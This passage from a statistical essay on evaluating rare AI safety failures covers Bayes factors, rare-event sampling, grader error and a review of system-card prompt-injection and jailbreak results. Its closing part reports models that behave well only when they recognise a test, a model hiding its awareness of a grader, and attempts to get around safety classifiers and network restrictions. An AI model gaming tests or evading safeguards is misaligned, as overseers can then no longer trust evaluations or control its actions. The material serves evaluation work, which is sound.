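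A bell curve with the bias and scatter seen for whole functions would produce an eightfold underestimate about once in 280 estimates, yet one occurred among 12. An error model with heavier tails would be safer, since an underestimate can lead to a false pass. The evaluator must also assume that errors on a new system resemble those in the published tests. Grading more responses reduces the sampling error but not the error that arises if the line bends.

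*Importance sampling* avoids the straight-line assumption. It weights each failure from the amplified model by the ratio of its probability under the real model to its probability under the amplified one. This works well if the amplified model produces every important kind of failure. If it misses some, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage, the estimate can be badly wrong. On one of the whole-function tasks, importance sampling gave about one-eightieth of the true rate, while ALE's estimate was 31% too high.

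### Reaching rare failures in steps

Another method, *subset simulation*, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one response in ten is somewhat close to a failure, one in ten of those is closer still, and so on for five steps, the failure rate is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. The method estimates the probability of each step separately, using a random search to generate new cases that pass the previous step. With 20,000 samples per step, it needs about 100,000 in total, while a direct estimate with a 10% error needs ten million.

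Engineers normally have to define closeness to failure by hand. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns it from labelled examples, by measuring where each case falls inside a neural network's internal representation. The first test added small disturbances to 100 images given to a network that reads handwritten digits. The average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with an older form of subset simulation. However, the failure rate averaged 0.4%, and the method used about two-thirds of the million samples per image used in the direct count, so this test shows the method's accuracy more than any savings in samples.

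The second test of SCARCE used jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B, which succeeded 5–25% of the time. To get a rare event, the researchers multiplied these rates by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as one in 1,000. The estimates were within 2.6% of the resulting targets on average, although the targets were uncertain by about 28%. The test therefore shows that SCARCE can recover a rare rate constructed this way, but not that it can find a failure that even attackers rarely trigger.

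The jailbreak version also needs a correction, because being close to known failures is not the same as failing. The correction multiplies the estimate by the share of close cases that are real failures and divides it by the share of real failures that count as close. When Wang and colleagues switched to another kind of attack, the old correction gave an error of about 42%, and a new one reduced it to 2.9%. Fitting a new correction requires labelled failures from the new attack, which the evaluator may not have.

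SCARCE guarantees with 95% confidence that its estimate is at most 20 times too high. This can support a fail by showing that the true rate is at least a twentieth of the estimate. The guarantee doesn't limit underestimates, so it can't support a pass. To compute a Bayes factor, the evaluator would have to model the error of the whole chain, for example from the scatter of repeated runs. The evaluator would also have to add separate distributions for the two shares in the correction, because repeated runs that use the same correction would all have the same error from it.

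The method of Liu and colleagues is easier to fit into a Bayes factor. It pauses many responses partway through, copies the ones that look most likely to end in failure, and drops some of the others. Each copy carries only part of the original's weight, so the estimate is right on average even if the predictions of failure are poor. With enough responses, the estimate approximately follows a bell curve, which the evaluator can use to calculate a likelihood under each hypothesis. The evaluator would still have to estimate the curve's variance, and if no response in a run fails, the estimated variance would wrongly be zero.

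### Counting responses until the first failure

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, measure how many responses to a prompt it takes to get an unsafe one. If the responses are independent and the prompt's failure rate is $p$, it takes $1/p$ responses on average. For most prompts, the evaluator stops sampling before seeing a failure and knows only that it takes more responses than were sampled. Medical researchers have the same problem when a patient is still alive at the end of a study.

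The method trains a model to predict, from a prompt's text, how many responses it will take to get an unsafe one, then uses a separate set of prompts to correct the predictions. It gives each new prompt a lower bound, chosen so that about 90% of prompts produce no unsafe response before reaching their bound. Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 prompts with the small model Llama 3.2 1B, generating about 30 million responses and using an automatic classifier to label the toxic ones. This share stayed close to 90% at every sampling budget they tried, but they capped the bounds below 2,400 responses, far too few to test the method on failures as rare as one in a million.

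The guarantee allows dependence between responses to the same prompt, but it assumes the prompts are independent draws from the population of interest. Its coverage is also only an average over prompts. If one prompt in ten failed every time and the rest never failed, a bound of 1,000 responses for every prompt would still have 90% coverage, even though the system failed on 10% of its responses. An evaluator also can't assume 90% coverage for just the prompts with the highest bounds.

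The bound has no likelihood, so it can't be used directly in a Bayes factor, but the data behind it can. If every prompt has the same failure rate $p$, a prompt that first fails on response $t$ contributes $p(1-p)^{t-1}$ to the likelihood, and one that the evaluator abandons after $c$ safe responses contributes $(1-p)^c$. Multiplying these together gives the same Bayes factor as counting failures, so Kaur's limit still applies. If rates vary between prompts, the evaluator has to model that variation, for example with the beta distribution used earlier for clustering, and the result depends heavily on how many prompts the model assigns failure rates too low to observe.

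## Checking a finished evaluation

A reviewer cannot judge from the failure count alone whether a finished evaluation supports the developer's claim. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists no successes in 1,290 attempts to hijack the model through a web browser. That result could give a Bayes factor from 5 to 320 million in favour of "acceptable", depending on the analysis prior and how strongly the attempts are correlated.

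### What to ask for

The reviewer needs the items below, preferably from a plan that the evaluator registered before testing.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Trial unit and number of trials | "None in 1,290" and "none in 129" can describe the same run |
| Number of failures, in the same unit | A count of prompts divided by a count of responses is not a failure rate |
| Responses per prompt, and ρ | They determine how much information the repeats add |
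| Acceptable and unacceptable rates | The Bayes factor compares only these |
| Analysis prior | A flat prior can turn nine clean trials into strong evidence |
| Design prior | An optimistic one makes a small evaluation look powerful |
| Evidence threshold | An evaluator who sets it afterwards can choose one that the result meets |
| Stopping rule, and any abandoned runs | Extra looks and fresh starts make a false pass more likely |
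| Chances of a correct pass, correct fail, false pass and false alarm | They show what the evaluation could detect, at stated failure rates |
| Grader's error rates | Wrong labels can outnumber real failures |

Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields, and developers already have most of the information needed to fill them in. The template covers performance on reworded prompts and unfamiliar attacks, but it has no field for the stopping rule or the grader's error rates.

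A reviewer can sometimes work out an unreported number of responses from the percentages. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 refused 0.17% of the time on 300 harmless election prompts. One refusal in 300 would be 0.33%, so there must have been more than 300 responses. One in 600 is 0.17%, which fits the company's practice of combining results with extended reasoning switched on and off. The model's perfect score on 300 harmful election prompts therefore probably comes from 600 responses too. The Bayes factor favoring a failure rate of 0.5% over 2% is then 95 if each prompt counts as one trial, and about 9,000 if all 600 responses are independent.

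### A clean result under three priors

The browser test concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Anthropic used 129 scenarios with attacks from professional red-teamers, allowed ten attempts at each, and used a program to check whether each attack worked. Auto mode is a set of safeguards that screens incoming data for injected instructions and blocks dangerous actions. No attempt succeeded when it was on.

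The table gives the Bayes factor for this result under three analysis priors.

| Analysis prior | Each scenario is one trial | Ten attempts per scenario, ρ = 0.5 | 1,290 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5% against exactly 2% | 7.1 | 300 | 320 million |
| 1% cut-off, Beta(1, 99) | 5.2 | 69 | 680,000 |
| 1% cut-off, flat | 267 | 4,300 | 43 million |

Only the flat prior gives a Bayes factor above 10 if each scenario is one trial, but all three priors do if ρ is 0.5. The reviewer can't estimate ρ from a run without failures and has to use other data. Attacks on Opus 5 sometimes succeeded in the same scenarios without safeguards, and those counts suggest a ρ of 0.5 to 0.6. The counts for Claude Sonnet 5 suggest 0.1 to 0.2. A cautious reviewer would use the middle column.

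Even that column assumes that the scenarios are independent. Several scenarios may use the same attack technique, and the browser results don't include the number of techniques. If there were 30, and each either always worked or never did, the Bayes factor for the two exact rates would be only 1.6. The reviewer should also ask whether the red-teamers could refine their attacks against auto mode, since attacks designed for an unprotected model are a weaker test of the safeguards. The browser results also don't include an acceptable rate or an evidence threshold. The reviewer can supply both, but can't check whether the evaluation met a standard the developer set in advance.

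Auto mode deserves much of the credit for the result reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though the headline mentions only the model. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts on Opus 5 with extended reasoning succeeded, and attackers got through in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Against Claude Mythos 5, 29.7% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and none with auto mode. The clean result therefore applies to the model and its safeguards together, and a customer who runs the model without auto mode can't rely on it.

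Anthropic's computer-use test shows that a large number of attempts can provide little evidence. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. It succeeded in 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%), all in the same scenario. If the attempts were independent, the Bayes factor would be about 2 billion in favour of a 0.5% rate over a 2% rate. If attempts in the same scenario have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the Bayes factor is 0.8, which is almost no evidence either way.

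### Four prompts in 328

The Claude 2 result discussed earlier is easy to misread because it counts flagged prompts rather than harmful responses. The testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged 4 prompts. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled, which is a failure rate of 0.24% to 1.22% per response.

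The table shows the Bayes factor for failure rates of 0.5% and 2% under different readings of the same result.

| Reading | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 4 failures in 328 prompts | 0.54 |
| 4 failures in 1,640 independent responses | 240 million |
| 20 failures in 1,640 independent responses | 0.04 |
| 4 to 20 failures on four prompts, ρ = 0.6 | 57 to 70 |
| 4 to 20 failures on four prompts, ρ = 0.9 | about 1.5 |

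The top row is about the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, and the others are about the share of responses that are harmful. The last two rows show that the missing ρ matters far more than the missing number of harmful responses. Kaur notes that about half of the responses sampled from one flagged prompt were problematic. This suggests that failures clustered, but one prompt is not enough to estimate how strongly.

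### What the evaluation could have shown

A reviewer can also calculate the power and error probabilities from the number of trials, to see what an evaluation of that size could show. Kelter and Pawel use these probabilities for planning, where the planner sets them first and solves for the number of trials. The probabilities don't depend on the observed count, so it is legitimate to calculate them after the evaluation.

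The next table does this for the browser test, with rates of 0.5% and 2% and a threshold of 10. The left column treats each scenario as one trial. The right column uses failure rates per attempt and counts the scenarios in which any of the ten attempts succeeded.

| | Each scenario is one trial | Ten attempts per scenario, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass with | impossible | 0–2 failed scenarios |
| Fail with | 4 or more | 6 or more |
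| 0.5% system passes | 0% | 71% |
| 2% system passes (false pass) | 0% | 2.0% |
| 2% system fails | 26% | 75% |
| 0.5% system fails (false alarm) | 0.4% | 1.2% |

If each scenario counts as one trial, no system could have passed the test, because a pass requires at least 152 trials without a failure. The perfect score is then inconclusive. If ρ is 0.5, the test was a reasonable size, though a system with a 0.5% failure rate would still not have passed nearly 30% of the time.

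The reviewer should choose the two rates without looking at the results. *Observed power* breaks this rule by treating the failure rate from the evaluation as the true rate. It gives no information beyond the p-value. In a one-sided 5% test based on the bell curve, a p-value of 0.05 always means an observed power of 50%, and a p-value of 0.22 always means 19%, regardless of sample size. In the extreme case of a clean run, the observed rate is zero, so the calculation gives a 100% chance of another clean run.

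The "observed power" field in Kaur's template avoids this problem despite its name, because Kaur asks for the power to detect a difference that the evaluator specified in advance.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of passes. The share of trials that it flags is

$$p_{\text{flagged}} = 0.90\,p + 0.01\,(1-p)$$

A true failure rate of 0.5% then appears as 1.445%, and a true rate of 2% appears as 2.78%. The apparent rates differ by a factor of about two instead of four, mostly because the grader flags some passes as failures. In 1,000 trials of the better system, it flags between four and five real failures and about ten passes.

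An evaluator who ignored these errors and used the 521-trial plan would reject many good systems. A system that fails 0.5% of trials would pass the evaluation 13% of the time instead of 88%, and would fail it 48% of the time. Repeating the calculation with the two apparent rates gives a plan of 1,198 trials that allows up to 21 flags.

Having a person check every flagged response takes much less work, because there will be only a few. If the person removes all the false flags, the apparent rates become 0.45% and 1.8%. The plan then needs 579 trials and allows four confirmed failures.

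These plans assume that the evaluator knows the grader's error rates. When a grader flags 1.445% of trials, the true failure rate is 0.5% if it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of passes, but about 2% if it catches only 72% of failures and never flags a pass. More trials would give a more precise estimate of the flagged share but wouldn't show which explanation is right. For that, the evaluator needs to test the grader on more responses with known labels. If the grader catches 18 of 20 known failures, its estimated catch rate is 90%, but the 95% lower limit is 72%.

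In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) use Clopper-Pearson limits to control the errors of an AI judge. They compare its verdicts on factual questions with reference labels, then set a confidence threshold below which it gives no verdict. The guarantee on errors holds for a threshold fixed in advance. Searching many thresholds on the same data weakens it, so they also report a version with a Bonferroni correction.

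Badshah and colleagues limit the overall share of wrong verdicts, but a judge that never flagged anything would be wrong only 2% of the time on a system with a 2% failure rate. A safety evaluator would therefore need separate limits for missed failures and false flags. A person should also review the cases on which the judge gives no verdict, because leaving them out could remove many of the real failures.

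### Comparing attack success rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*), and the reported rates must measure them accurately (*measurement validity*). The paper asks evaluators to make these quantities explicit by defining what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks represent, and what resources and information the attacker has.

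Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a paper by Huang and colleagues that reported 89% success for a new attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older attack. The new attack had 392 responses per prompt in which to succeed, while the older one had a single response. With a 1% chance of success per response, an attacker with 392 tries would succeed at least once 98% of the time, so the difference between 89% and 31% doesn't show that the new attack is better. In their own test on a smaller Llama 2 model, Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% without a jailbreak by sending the original prompts 50 times at a high temperature.

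The judge can also make a comparison invalid. In another of their examples, attacks truly succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But it overcounts successes for one system and undercounts them for the other, so it reports rates of 60% and 46%. A larger sample would only make this false difference look more certain. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack.

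A reviewer could apply these conditions to the coding results for Opus 5. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded in 7.03% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.56% on Opus 5, both with extended reasoning. An automated attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios against "a previous set of models". If that set included Opus 4.8, the attacker had trained against Opus 4.8 but not Opus 5, which could explain part of the improvement.

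### What more trials cannot repair

The prompts may not represent the requests that the system will get in use, and some may be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy. A model that answers harmless prompts like these gets a high failure rate for being helpful.

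A benchmark can also leave out important kinds of requests. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was about 0.18 between benchmark prompts and about 0.06 between benchmark prompts and real queries. As Kaur notes, the real queries were mostly ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

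Suppose 5% of real requests are in a language that the evaluator never tested, and the system fails on all of them. It could pass any number of English trials and still fail on 5% of requests in use. If $u$ is the upper bound on the failure rate for the tested kinds of request and $w$ is the share of use that the tests leave out, the most that the evaluator can claim is

$$p_{\text{use}} \le (1-w)\,u + w$$

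With 520 clean trials, $u$ is 0.57%, so the bound on the failure rate in use is about 5.5%. Further trials in English would bring the bound closer to 5% but never below it. An evaluator who has tested every kind of request, but in the wrong proportions, is better off because they can weight the results to match real use.

A model that behaves differently under test causes a similar problem. If it fails 2% of the time in use but recognises three-quarters of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, its measured failure rate is 0.5%. If it recognises every test, each extra trial strengthens the wrong conclusion, and after 1,000 trials without a failure the Bayes factor would be about 4 million in favour of "acceptable".

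The model's written reasoning may not reveal whether it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic found that Opus 5 voiced such suspicions less often than several other recent Claude models, for unclear reasons. But when Anthropic analyzed the model's internal workings, it found cases in which Opus 5 was aware of a grader without saying so.

Monitoring real use provides evidence that doesn't depend on the choice of test prompts. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. To bound the true rate of attempts, a reviewer would need the number of completions checked and the share of such attempts that the monitor catches.
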